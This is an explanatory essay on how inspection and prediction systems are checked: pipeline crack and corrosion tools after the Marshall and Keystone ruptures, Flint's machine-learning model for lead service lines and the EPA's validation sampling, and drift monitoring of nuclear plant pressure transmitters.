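Different defects need different tools. Some tools magnetise the steel and sense where the field leaks out, which reveals metal lost to corrosion. Others measure wall thickness by timing an ultrasonic echo. To find cracks, a tool sends ultrasound into the wall at an angle, so a crack reflects it back. Software then picks out the signals and estimates the size of each defect, and an analyst decides what kind of defect it is. The sensors can miss a defect, and the software or the analyst can misread one that the sensors recorded.

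According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), a 2009 inspection of one 293-mile pipeline identified 273,759 areas of metal loss. Only 6,791 of them, about 2.5%, met the operator's criteria for excavation.

To find a defect, the crew measures along the pipe from a known weld, then uncovers the pipe and cleans it. A laser scanner or a depth gauge measures corrosion on the outside, and ultrasonic probes measure cracks and internal corrosion. The Pipeline Operators Forum's *Field verification procedures for in-line inspection* (2021), industry guidance since revised, warns that wrong field measurements have caused significant problems. It includes a procedure for crews who dig up the wrong length of pipe. It also says that many operators only want to confirm the reported defect, and neglect what they could learn from the dig about the whole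 inspection.

These two purposes call for different levels of care. *Improving confidence in ILI data through in-field verification*, published by the inspection company ROSEN, points out that a rough measurement may be good enough for a repair, which has a safety margin built in, but not for judging the tool, when a few excavated defects may represent thousands that stay buried.

### Accepting or rejecting an inspection

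Inspection companies publish an accuracy figure for each tool. For metal loss, a common claim is that the reported depth, as a percentage of wall thickness, is within 10 percentage points of the true depth 80% of the time. If the tool reports a depth of 40%, the true depth should usually be between 30% and 50%.

To check the claim, an engineer draws a unity plot, with the tool's depths on one axis and the crew's measurements on the other. A reading that matches the crew's measurement falls on the diagonal, and a line on either side marks the tolerance. The engineer calculates the share of points between the two lines and compares it with the claimed 80%.

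The industry standard for this work is API 1163, the American Petroleum Institute's *In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (third edition, 2021). It makes the pipeline operator, rather than the inspection company, ultimately responsible for confirming the results. Irth's *API 1163 3rd Edition*, a software company's guide, describes three levels of validation. Level 1 uses existing records and earlier inspections, and suits pipelines with few or minor defects. Level 2 needs at least six measurements and tests whether the share of them within tolerance is consistent with the tool's claimed accuracy. Level 3 needs at least ten measurements and estimates the tool's actual accuracy, including any tendency to read too deep or too shallow.

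Six or ten measurements give only a rough check of the claimed 80%. If only five of ten excavated defects fall within the tolerance, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 19% to 81%, which just includes 80%. Ten out of ten would not prove the claim either, because that interval extends down to 69%. With 100 measurements, 70 within tolerance would be enough to reject the claim.

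The standard directs the operator to reject the inspection when the whole interval lies below the claimed figure. Tom Bubenik, a consultant who helped write the first edition and edit the third, applied this test to 100 past inspections for metal loss. In Pipeline Things' *Statistically Speaking... We Have a Problem* (2025), a podcast interview, he said that about 40 failed outright and 13 had too few measurements to test. He said 20 to 25 passed, and some of the others might have passed with more digging.

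He accepted that the results could look worse than normal because his firm had analysed these inspections for other purposes. Irth reports an even worse result, with only one of 21 inspection providers meeting the usual claim of 10 points at 80%, though it sells software for this kind of validation. Neither figure measures how well tools size cracks. The industry's research body, PRCI, has extended its validation guidelines to cracks and dents.

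Rejecting an inspection could mean paying for another one. Bubenik thinks rejection is usually the wrong response, and he wants the next edition of the standard to let operators look for a wider tolerance at which the inspection would pass. That seems sensible, since a tool that is accurate to 15 points still shows where the corrosion is, but the operator must then use 15 points in every later calculation and dig more. American law doesn't yet require operators to follow the third edition. *The Third Edition of API Standard 1163, In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (Cuervo and McQueen, 2022) explains that the federal rules incorporate the second edition. That edition left more of the validation optional, and Bubenik's interviewers confirmed in 2025 that it was still in force.

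### Which defects are worth digging up

The tolerance matters because a defect may be deeper than the tool reports. For example, a tool might report a defect 60% of the way through the wall, with a tolerance of ±10 percentage points at 80% confidence. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 80% of them fall within 1.28 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 10 ÷ 1.28, or about 7.8 points. Federal rules require immediate repair of metal loss deeper than 80% of the wall. For this defect to be that deep, the tool must have underestimated its depth by more than 20 points, or 2.56 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.5%.

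If the tool is accurate only to ±15 points, the standard deviation is 11.7 points and the chance rises to 4.4%. Even with the original tolerance, a defect that deepens by 10 points before the next inspection would by then have a 10% chance of exceeding 80%.

Whether 0.5% justifies a dig depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the defect fails before the next inspection, L the loss that a failure would cause and C the cost of excavating and repairing the pipe. Leaving the defect alone has an expected cost of p × L. Digging costs C and, if the repair works, avoids that loss. The operator should therefore dig when

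p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

The Keystone oil pipeline rupture of 2025 gives a realistic value for L. The *Failure Investigation Report* (2026) from the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), puts the total cost at about $52.7 million. Assuming a dig costs $100,000, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of failure exceeds 0.19%. If any depth beyond 80% counts as a failure, the defect in the example has an expected loss of about $275,000, so the operator should dig.

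The same calculation gives the reported depth at which a dig becomes worth its cost. The second row uses the clean-up cost of the 2010 spill at Marshall, Michigan, which had exceeded $767 million by 2012.

| Loss if the pipe fails | Tolerance of ±10 points | Tolerance of ±15 points |
|---|---|---|
| $52.7 million | 57% deep | 46% deep |
| $767 million | 52% deep | 37% deep |

An operator who believes an optimistic accuracy claim will therefore fail to dig up many defects that it should. The figures for the larger loss are rough because they depend on very rare errors, and real tools probably make large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts.

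The rule has other weaknesses. A company that counts only its own costs will set L too low, because some of the damage falls on neighbours and rivers. The rule also leaves out the value of what a dig reveals about the tool, which can justify excavating a few defects that are probably harmless. And a real pipe can burst when a defect is well under 80% deep if the defect is long or the pressure is high, so engineers usually calculate a failure pressure from the defect's length and depth.

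### Marshall, Michigan, 2010

On 25 July 2010, Enbridge's Line 6B oil pipeline burst in a wetland at Marshall and released about 843,000 gallons of crude oil. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil.

An ultrasonic inspection in 2005 found six crack features on the length of pipe that later burst. The rupture began at one of them, which was 51.6 inches long. A junior analyst at PII, the inspection company, classified all six as crack fields, meaning clusters of small cracks. During a final quality check, a supervisor changed the classification to "crack-like", the label for a single crack.

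Enbridge had different excavation rules for the two labels. It dug up a crack field if the longest crack in it was at least 2.5 inches long. It dug up a single crack only if the crack was deeper than 40% of the wall, or if the pipe's calculated burst pressure was below its test pressure of 796 pounds per square inch (psi). The long feature met neither condition for a single crack. After the accident, PII re-examined the signals and decided that the junior analyst had been right. The longest crack in the cluster measured 3.5 inches, so the NTSB concluded that the original label would probably have led to a dig.

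Enbridge's calculation also made the defect look less serious than it was. It used the wall thickness from the crack tool, 0.285 inches, instead of the pipe's nominal 0.25 inches. It ignored the tool's tolerance of 0.02 inches. It also left out corrosion, although the crack started at the bottom of a corroded area and the tool measured only from there. The effect of each omission is easy to work out from the investigators' figures:

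| What the calculation includes | Depth in inches | Share of the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Crack, with the tool's wall thickness | 0.063 | 22% |
| Crack, with the nominal wall thickness | 0.063 | 25% |
| Crack and tolerance | 0.083 | 33% |
| Crack, tolerance and deepest corrosion recorded there | 0.170 | 68% |

The last row is a pessimistic estimate because it assumes that the deepest corrosion and the deepest part of the crack coincide. But the NTSB reran Enbridge's software and found that correcting any one of these omissions would have put the feature on the list for excavation. Using the larger safety margin that Enbridge applied to corrosion, instead of the one it applied to cracks, would also have put it on the list.

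Another Enbridge pipeline had already ruptured at Glenavon, Saskatchewan, in 2007, from a similar crack that the company had also assessed and left in place. Enbridge then started to include tool tolerances in its calculations for that pipeline but never went back to the 2005 data for Line 6B.

In 2012, federal rules required a remedy within 180 days for "a potential crack indication that when excavated is determined to be a crack". They did not specify which indications an operator had to excavate. A PHMSA official told investigators that the agency expected operators to dig up all cracks, but Enbridge was not doing so.

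Enbridge was also slow to accept inspection data. Operators had 180 days after an inspection to get enough information to decide whether a defect was a threat. Enbridge treated revisions to a 2007 corrosion report as a reason to wait, and did not lower the pressure for those defects until July 2009, more than 600 days after the inspection. The track waiver has a similar weakness, because its deadlines start only when a reviewer validates the data.

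### How the control room read the alarms

Line 6B burst during a planned shutdown. Within about five minutes, the control room in Edmonton received a severe leak alarm from software that compares the oil entering a pipeline with the oil leaving it. The analyst responsible for the software attributed the alarm to column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms in the pipe. The alarm then cleared, as these alarms do when the oil stops flowing, and the operators stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall.

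The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the alarms returned. Company procedure required operators to shut down if they could not close such a bubble within ten minutes, but the shift lead and the analyst on duty told the operator to keep pumping. After nearly an hour, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, yet only 71,000 gallons had arrived at the far end. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking. They shut the line down, then restarted it at 7:20 for another half hour. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the spill.

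A crack inspection tool was in the pipeline that night. Staff had closed valves at a pump station for it, which gave them another reason to expect odd readings.

The operator, the shift lead and an on-call supervisor could each have stopped the pumps. The NTSB found that they all deferred to the same analyst, although his job was to judge whether the alarm was valid, not to propose restarting the line with more pumping power. Adding reviewers does little good if they do not look for evidence themselves.

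That evidence was available outside the control room. Residents began calling 911 about a strong smell at 9:25 p.m., less than four hours after the rupture. Control room staff learned of the leak at 11:17 the next morning, when a gas utility worker reported oil on the ground, and began closing valves within five minutes. A rule against restarting a pipeline after a severe leak alarm until someone has inspected the suspect section could have prevented most of the spill.

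### Keystone, North Dakota, 2025

The Keystone pipeline burst near Fort Ransom, North Dakota, on 8 April 2025 and spilled about 3,500 barrels (147,000 gallons) of oil onto farmland. The response was much faster than at Marshall. An employee at the nearby pump station heard a bang, saw the oil and shut the station down. The control room isolated the damaged section in under nine minutes.

The operator, South Bow, disclosed in November 2025 that a fatigue crack had caused the failure, as OK Energy Today's *Fatigue blamed on Keystone pipeline oil leak* (2025) reported. According to PHMSA, the factory had misaligned the pipe's lengthwise weld, which concentrated stress there. Vibration during transport by rail or truck started a crack that extended about 10% of the way through the wall before the pipeline opened in 2010. Changes in pressure deepened the crack over the next 15 years, and it had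 penetrated 79% of the wall by the time the pipe burst.

Ultrasonic crack tools inspected the place in April and September 2020, and neither inspection detected a crack. Consultants calculated that the crack was then 30% to 50% as deep as the wall was thick, which was deep enough for the tool to detect under its specification. They worked backwards using an assumed starting crack and the known pressure cycles, so this depth is less certain than a measurement. But even 30% of this wall, about 0.116 inches, is nearly three times the minimum detectable depth for the older tool used at Marshall.

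After a similar pipe burst near Edinburg, North Dakota, in October 2019, South Bow's predecessor focused its inspection programme on this kind of crack, in and beside the lengthwise weld. The second run in 2020 may have added little because both runs used ultrasound on the same misaligned weld, whose shape may have interfered with the signal. PHMSA does not explain why the tools failed.

PHMSA argues that the operator could have checked its inspections with a hydrostatic spike test, which briefly raises the pressure in a water-filled pipe far above its normal level. A crack that is too deep bursts during the test and releases water instead of oil. The suggested pressure works out to roughly 1,850 to 1,890 psi, about one and a half times the pressure at which the pipe ruptured. PHMSA does not claim that a test in 2020 would certainly have burst this crack, but if the pipe had survived, the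 test would at least have shown how much strength it had left. The test also does not depend on an ultrasonic signal.

A pressure test takes the pipeline out of service and does not measure the cracks that survive it, so operators have reasons to prefer inspection tools. Enbridge told the NTSB that in-line inspection was more effective, and it had not pressure-tested Line 6B since building it. However, earlier inspections had also failed to identify the cracking that caused the 2019 Edinburg rupture, so a pressure test on Keystone after that rupture would have been a reasonable precaution.

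The regulator instead had to impose safeguards after the rupture. It ordered South Bow to review ten years of inspection reports, according to World Pipelines' *USDOT issues Corrective Action Order for Keystone pipeline spill*. It also limited the pressure at restart to 1,000 psi, compared with 1,252 psi when the pipeline failed.

### The defects that nobody digs up

Verification digs elsewhere on Keystone could have confirmed everything the inspection tool reported without revealing this crack. Operators dig where the inspection has flagged something, and checking only the alarms gives very little information about the detection rate.

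An inspection report can also omit a defect that the tool recorded. In January 2010 another Enbridge pipeline ruptured near Neche, North Dakota, less than five months after an ultrasonic crack inspection. PHMSA found that the tool had recorded the defect but somebody had misclassified it during the analysis. The defect was therefore missing from the list Enbridge received, and Enbridge could not have chosen to excavate it under any criteria.

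The choice of digs can mislead the operator about sizing accuracy. A tool might meet its claim exactly, with the standard deviation of 7.8 points from the earlier example, and inspect a pipeline with 1,000 defects that are 40% deep and 20 that are 60% deep. If the operator digs up every defect reported at 55% or more, it will dig up 42 on average. Of these, 27 will be 40% defects whose depth the tool overstated by at least 15 points. Only 13 of the 42 readings will be within tolerance, so the operator would wrongly reject the inspection. It would also leave five of the 60% defects in the ground.

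The effect is usually smaller in real pipelines, where defects vary in depth, but it may explain some of the failures in Bubenik's study, because the operators chose their digs by their normal procedures, which tend to favour high readings. A reporting threshold causes a similar distortion. If the inspection company omits anything that appears shallower than 10%, the data can exclude defects whose depth was underestimated but still include those whose depth was overestimated. *Estimating Measurement Performance With Truncated Data Sets* (Skow, 2022) proposes a statistical model that allows for the missing readings.

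Digging up a random sample of flagged defects, including ones with modest readings, would give a fairer estimate of how accurately the tool sizes defects. Random digs where the tool found nothing are much less useful, because dangerous cracks are rare. The main Keystone line in the United States is about 1,084 miles long, or about 95,000 sections of 60 feet. If one section contained a dangerous crack, 1,000 random digs would have about a 1% chance of finding it. A pressure test is a better check for dangerous cracks that the tool missed, because it puts every section in the tested length under load at once.

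Software that learns to classify inspection signals would have the same blind spot if engineers trained and tested it only on excavated defects. Those defects come from places that earlier software and analysts already considered suspicious, so a low error rate on them would not show that the new software could find a crack like Keystone's. A better test would use pipelines left out of training and include old recordings from places that later ruptured. The sensors picked up the defects at Marshall and Neche, and a useful classifier should recognise them without being given the rupture locations.

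## Lead water pipes: checking the pipes a model calls safe

A service line is the pipe that connects a building to the water main under the street. American builders often used lead for these lines before a federal ban became enforceable in 1988. Lead can damage children's brains and raise adults' risk of heart disease, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) knows of no safe level in drinking water.

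A lead line is lead from the day it is installed, so it has no warning time and needs only one reliable inspection. But most of the line is underground, so some water systems use machine learning to predict which lines are lead. The method became well known in Flint, Michigan.

### Flint's records and the model

In April 2014 a state-appointed manager switched Flint's water supply to the Flint River to save money. Officials failed to treat the new water against corrosion, and the old pipes released lead into it. By 2016 the city was starting to replace the pipes, but it did not know where they were. Its main records were annotated maps and more than 100,000 handwritten index cards from the water department's basement.

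*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared these records with what people later saw in the ground. Of 1,489 lines that the records listed as copper, 355 (24%) had lead in the public section, between the main and the edge of the property. Of 84 listed as lead, 24 were copper throughout. In the first large round of digging, the records indicated lead at 40% of the homes, but crews found it at 96%.

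The researchers trained a model on the lines that crews had already uncovered, using XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A second statistical layer pulled the estimates for precincts with few excavations towards the city average. A home's age, value and location were the most informative features. The unreliable city records also helped, as did reports from inspectors who had looked at the private section of the line in people's basements.

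The city had chosen the early excavation sites from homes where it expected lead, in only three neighbourhoods, so a model trained on them would overestimate the lead elsewhere. The researchers therefore asked for some holes to be dug mainly to collect data. A hydrovac truck, which loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it away, could expose a line for about $250, although it failed 20% to 25% of the time because of pavement. The researchers chose some of these sites to represent the city and others because they were of particular interest. The algorithm they proposed favours homes with a predicted risk near 70%, because digging there provides more information for the model than digging at a home that almost certainly has lead.

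Checking a line with a hydrovac first can also avoid the cost of an unnecessary full excavation. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a line and $2,500 for a full excavation that found a safe one. A hydrovac hole costs $250, so checking first saves money on average when the chance of a safe line is above 10%. If a quarter of the hydrovac holes fail, the break-even point rises to about 13%.

Up to September 2017, 81.2% of Flint's replacement visits found a line that needed replacing. The model deserves only part of the credit for this hit rate, or precision, because Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that it influenced replacements less than it influenced hydrovac inspections. In a simulation using the homes that crews had already visited, the proposed algorithm reached a hit rate of 98%, which has never been achieved in the field, and cut the cost of each successful replacement from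 $5,818 to $5,196.

Of 1,606 homes kept out of training, the model classified 91.6% correctly. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 27%, but it seems to have swapped the labels, since it also reports that the model caught 97% of hazardous lines. The other figures fit only if the model wrongly called 3% of the hazardous lines safe and raised false alarms on 27% of the safe ones.

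About 78% of these homes had hazardous lines, so even with only 3% missed, about 37 of the roughly 300 homes the model would have called safe, or one in eight, would have had a hazardous line. In a district where only 10% of lines are hazardous, the same error rates would make fewer than one "safe" label in 200 wrong. The test may also have been too easy, because neighbouring homes often have similar pipes and a random split puts neighbours in both the training and test data. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) describes avoiding this by putting each neighbourhood entirely in one set or the other.

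### The 2018 excavations

At the end of 2017 Flint hired AECOM, a national engineering firm, to run the replacement programme. AECOM did not follow the model's ranking. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprint of Alexis Madrigal's article for The Atlantic, gives the results:

| Period | Homes checked | Homes with lines to replace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
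| 2018, to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |

AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, blamed a bad handover. The firm signed its contract three months late, never overlapped with the previous team and, he said, received only a heat map of the city. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's developers, said that his team had offered a score for every address and that Wong had not answered five emails.

Mayor Karen Weaver wanted work in every ward and at every house on the chosen blocks, because residents complained when crews worked on a neighbour's home and skipped theirs. In mid-2018, crews found lead in lines that had looked like copper through the small hydrovac holes, so Weaver ordered full excavations. Wong said that people would not trust a computer model to tell them their pipes were safe.

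The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group suing the city, argued that Flint had abandoned its duty to remove lead as quickly as possible. The state said it would suspend payments. In 2019 the city returned to the model, and Webb and colleagues report that the hit rate rose nearly to its earlier level. A resident told the city council, "They should've been using the model" (reprinted in Water Online, 2019).

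Webb and colleagues use the hit rate *r* to calculate the cost of replacing *N* lines, at $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a wasted excavation:

C = 5,000N + 3,000N(1/r − 1)

Each replacement costs about $6,300 at a hit rate of 70% and $22,000 at 15%. The $22,000 figure is too high for 2018 as a whole, because many of that year's holes were hydrovac holes, which cost $300 or less each.

The fall from 70% to 15% is some evidence that the model helped, but it doesn't measure the model's effect, because the contractor, the neighbourhoods and the digging method all changed at about the same time. Earlier crews had already replaced many of the lines that were easiest to find, and the city turned out to have fewer lead lines than people first estimated. Nobody tested the model against a simple rule, such as digging at the oldest homes first. The people who published the comparison had also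 built the model.

Comparing districts within 2018 avoids some of these problems because the contractor and year were the same. From January to August, crews found lead at 156 of 163 homes (96%) in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted 80%. In the Second Ward, which the model ranked among the least likely to have lead, they found it at 46 of 1,220 homes (4%). The ranking clearly contained useful information, but AECOM concentrated its digging in areas where lead was rare.

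The wasted excavations let crews check the pipes at many homes that the model ranked low, which a programme with a high hit rate cannot do. In the five precincts with the most excavations, the model's predictions imply about 300 hazardous lines among 1,565 homes, but crews found about 130. The model's errors there were mostly overestimates of the risk.

### Using a model to rule lead out

Flint used its model mainly to decide where to dig first, so a false alarm cost money and a missed lead pipe took longer to reach. Water systems can now ask their state regulator to accept a prediction as the official record for a pipe that nobody has seen. If that prediction misses lead, the pipe stays in the ground labeled "non-lead".

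*LCRI Service Line Inventories*, EPA's August 2026 guidance, encourages this use of models, including AI. It also counts a simple random sample as a model. If a water system inspects a random sample of its unknown lines and finds no lead, the state may let it label all the others non-lead. If it finds lead, it may have to model parts of the system separately or use other methods. The state sets the confidence level and the margin of error.

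The University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* describes how the Flint research grew into BlueConduit, a start-up that serves other communities. BlueConduit welcomed the EPA's new guidance. In *EPA's new LCRI tips documents*, a post on the company's blog, McGrath (2026) calls it the agency's clearest approval yet, though she notes that states still decide. Environmental activists fear that the guidance offers utilities workarounds that could delay replacement, according to *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026).

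### The federal validation rule

The main safeguard against wrong labels is in the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, which the EPA issued in October 2024 as *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024). Most water systems must validate a sample of the lines they have labelled non-lead. *Lead and Copper Rule Improvements FAQ*, by the engineering consultancy CDM Smith, suggests that the EPA added this requirement because of machine learning and other methods in which nobody sees the pipe. The rule also requires most systems to replace their lead lines within ten years of 1 November 2027, and to replace galvanised steel lines that are, or ever were, downstream of lead.

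EPA (2024) sets out the procedure in a fact sheet. A water system lists its non-lead lines, then leaves out lines with records showing installation after a lead ban, lines that somebody has already seen at two points, and replacements for old lead or galvanised lines. The rest form the validation pool. A system with fewer than 1,500 lines in the pool must check 20% of them. Larger pools require between 322 checks, for 1,500 to 2,000 lines, and 384, for more than 50,000.

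The system chooses the lines at random, and somebody looks at the outside of each pipe in at least two places. They can dig, open the meter pit or look where the line enters the building. If the utility and the customer each own part of the line, they must check both parts. In Flint, for example, about a third of the verified lines in Abernethy and colleagues' data had a lead public section joined to a copper private one, so a person looking only in the basement would have seen copper.

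Most water systems have until 31 December 2034 to finish these checks. If they find a lead or galvanised line that needs replacing, they must correct the inventory, tell the state where the line is and how they came to mislabel it, and do whatever the state requires. The EPA advises them to work out with the state whether the error is isolated or the method is at fault. If the method is at fault, they may have to return other lines to "unknown" and investigate them again. Unlike the track waiver, which has defect limits, the procedure sets no number of errors at which the labels must be withdrawn.

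A state can waive validation for a water system that did equally strict checks before November 2027. It is good that this rewards early checking, but if the random sample that justified the labels also counts as their validation, nobody makes a second, independent check.

The American Water Works Association, a utility trade group, is challenging the whole rule in a federal appeals court in Washington. It argues that the EPA cannot regulate pipes on private property and that ten years is too short. The EPA replied that utilities have enough control over the whole line and that the vast majority could finish in time, according to AP's *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* (2026). NRDC announced a hearing for 30 September 2026 in *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026), and no ruling had appeared by early October. Duyshart and Nober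 told county governments in *U.S. EPA releases guidance for compliance with lead pipe removal requirements* that the November 2027 deadline still stood when the EPA published its guidance.

### What a clean sample proves

When pipeline operators dig to verify flagged defects, they mostly test precision, the share of flagged defects that are real. Validation of water lines classified as non-lead is meant to find lead lines that were missed, and a simple probability calculation shows how many could remain undetected.

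Suppose a share *p* of the lines labelled safe are really lead. The chance that one random check finds a safe line is 1 − p, and the chance that 300 checks all do is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the largest share that could plausibly produce a clean result, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If checks of 300 lines find no lead, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the lines are lead, because a higher share would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians estimate this upper limit on the share as 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of checks, none of which found lead. Among 20,000 lines, a 1% limit still allows up to about 200 lead pipes. The true number may be zero, but we can't tell that from the sample.

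The calculation treats the supply of lines as endless. In a real pool, each check removes a line from those still in doubt. If D of the N lines are lead, the chance that a random sample of n misses all of them is

(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with D terms in all.

The correction matters only when the sample is a large part of the pool. With 300 clean checks, it lowers the limit from 199 lead pipes to 197 in a pool of 20,000 lines. In a pool of 400 lines, the limit is two.

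The same method shows what the EPA's sample sizes can establish if every check is clean:

| Lines in the pool | Checks required | Lead lines that could remain | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 12 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 2,000 | 322 | 16 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 361 | 39 | 0.8% |
| 20,000 | 381 | about 155 | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 384 | about 775 | 0.8% |

Assurance about any one home is weakest in the smallest systems, but the largest systems can be left with the most lead pipes. Above 1,500 lines, the required numbers of checks closely match the formula for an opinion poll with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, n = 384 ÷ (1 + 383/N). That formula is reasonable for estimating a share near 50%, but validation is meant to detect lead pipes among those called safe, which are much rarer. To be 95% sure that 20,000 pipes included fewer than ten lead ones, a utility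 would have to check about 5,200 and find no lead. To be 95% sure that there were none, it would have to check 19,000 and find no lead.

If one of the 381 sampled pipes is lead, the estimate for a pool of 20,000 is about 50 lead pipes, and the 95% upper limit rises to about 250. A utility that replaced only that pipe and treated it as an isolated error would probably leave dozens of others in place, unless it could show that the cause was specific to that address.

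These limits also hold only if the inspector never mistakes a lead line for a safe one. Flint's hydrovac crews sometimes did, and even a two-point check can miss a short piece of lead between the points. If a check detects only 90% of lead lines, the limit after 300 clean checks rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

### Why the sample must be random

Suppose 160 of the 20,000 lines are lead, all of them among the 2,000 lines in an old district. A random sample of 300 lines has about a 91% chance of including at least one lead pipe. But if crews choose 300 convenient meter pits in newer districts, they will find no lead, however many more they open there. The calculation would still give a limit of 1%, but that limit would apply only to the districts they sampled.

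An operator's experience can be biased in the same way. The EPA's guidance describes a fictional operator who has examined more than 200 lines in 23 years without seeing lead. He saw them when crews dug for repairs or changed meters, so they are not a random sample. In the example, the state accepts his signed statement, but the water system must still inspect a random 20% of its lines.

Refusals can also bias a random sample. If a utility cannot get onto private property, it must pick another line at random. This maintains the number of checks, but if access is hardest at old rented houses, the sample gradually shifts towards newer homes. A state could detect this by asking how many addresses the utility swapped out of the sample and how old those buildings were.

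Dividing a city into neighbourhoods, as the EPA suggests, is sensible because homes that one builder put up at the same time probably have similar pipes. But each neighbourhood then needs a large enough sample of its own. If a utility spreads 300 checks evenly over ten neighbourhoods of 2,000 lines each, it makes 30 checks in each one. Even if all 30 find no lead, about 9% of the lines in that neighbourhood could still be lead.

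### The household with the wrong label

Even with an error rate below 1%, a family can have a lead pipe that the inventory lists as copper. They have no reason to use a filter or ask for a replacement, and the label could stand until 2034 or longer. Validation probably won't find their pipe either. If 155 lead pipes remain among 20,000 lines, a sample of 381 will find about three. The others will stay in place unless the utility responds to those three by rechecking the rest of its labels.

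This is the best argument for Weaver's policy of digging everywhere. The argument against it is that while crews dig up copper pipes, people with lead pipes wait longer for replacements and are exposed to more lead. In a court filing, Schwartz estimated that between 4,964 and 6,119 Flint homes still had hazardous lines, after a year in which crews had checked more than 10,000.

Much of this conflict is about which homes to excavate first. Suppose a city has 10,000 unchecked homes and its crews can excavate 2,000 a year. A model puts 3,000 homes in a high-risk group, where 60% (1,800) have lead lines, and 7,000 in a low-risk group, where 1% (70) do.

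| | Average wait, high-risk group | Average wait, low-risk group | Total years of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, every home | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | about 4,700 |
| High-risk homes first, then the rest | 0.75 years | 3.25 years | about 1,600 |

Both plans check every home within five years, but following the ranking cuts total exposure by about two-thirds. The 70 households that the model wrongly ranked as low-risk wait nine months longer on average, and they wait indefinitely if the city stops after the high-risk group.

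Checking the remaining low-risk homes is expensive. At $3,000 for each full excavation, the city would spend about $300,000 for every lead line it found there. Using hydrovac holes at $250 each would reduce that to about $25,000, though some holes would fail and some would miss lead. A low score is a good reason to check a home last, but a much weaker reason never to check it. A city that cannot afford to check every home could at least inspect the low-risk homes with the highest scores, take a random sample of the others, and tell residents whether anyone has seen their pipe.

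## Nuclear plant sensors: calibrating only those that appear to drift

A sensor in a nuclear plant can be accurate one year and wrong the next, so technicians have to keep checking it. American plants have traditionally checked their safety-related pressure, level and flow transmitters by hand at each refuelling, typically every 18 months. Since 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, has allowed technicians at six reactors to check mainly the transmitters that appear to have drifted.

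The approved method is statistical and uses no machine learning. It averages the readings of transmitters that measure the same thing and flags any whose reading is too far from the average. Operators of machine-learning systems could still copy its main safeguard, a scheduled physical check of some sensors that the software has not flagged.

### Why technicians calibrated every transmitter

A transmitter converts pressure into an electrical signal. Engineers use the difference in pressure between two points to calculate the water level in a tank or the flow through a pipe. The signals go to systems that shut down the reactor or start emergency cooling when a reading crosses a set limit. If a transmitter reads 20 psi too low, the high-pressure shutdown starts only when the real pressure is 20 psi above the intended limit.

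To calibrate a transmitter, a technician applies known pressures with test equipment whose accuracy is traceable to a national standard. The technician compares the transmitter's output with the known values and adjusts the transmitter if the error exceeds the tolerance. The plant's licence requires calibration at fixed intervals, whatever the transmitter's condition.

Technicians find nothing to correct in most of these checks, because about 90% of transmitters hold their calibration for longer than a fuel cycle, according to figures in the NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). An unnecessary check exposes the technician to radiation and risks miscalibrating an accurate instrument, which are two of the reasons for change given in Florida Power & Light's *Fleet License Amendment Request 25-01* (2025), covering seven reactors in the NextEra group.

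### One transmitter drifting, and four drifting together

Plants often install three or four transmitters for the same safety measurement, so online monitoring can compare their readings. Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), the Tennessee company that developed the approved method, collects the readings that the plant's computer stores during start-up, normal running and shutdown. An analyst removes spikes and stuck values, and software then calculates the average for each group of transmitters and how far each transmitter's readings are from it.

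Suppose four transmitters measure a true pressure of 2,250 psi, and the software flags any reading more than 10 psi from the average:

| | A | B | C | D | Average | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 2,251 | 2,249 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,250 | None |
| D drifts 20 psi low | 2,251 | 2,249 | 2,250 | 2,230 | 2,245 | D |
| B, C and D drift 20 psi low | 2,251 | 2,229 | 2,230 | 2,230 | 2,235 | A |
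| All four drift 20 psi low | 2,231 | 2,229 | 2,230 | 2,230 | 2,230 | None |

When D drifts alone, the software flags it, but D appears only 15 psi low because its own reading lowers the average. In a set of *n* transmitters, a lone drift of *d* appears as *d*(*n* − 1)/*n*. With a simple average, a transmitter in a set of four could drift about 13 psi before crossing the 10 psi limit, and one in a set of three could drift 15 psi. AMS also uses a technique called parity space, which removes an outlying transmitter before calculating the average. With D removed, the average returns to 2,250 psi and D's full error is visible.

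When all four transmitters drift together, they still agree as closely as they did when accurate, so comparing them with one another cannot reveal the error. The third case is arguably worse, because the software flags A, the only accurate transmitter. Removing A as an outlier then makes the three faulty transmitters look almost perfect.

A technician who checks transmitter A will find nothing wrong with it. The crew should then ask why an accurate transmitter disagreed with the other three, but false alarms are common enough that a busy crew might record this as another one.

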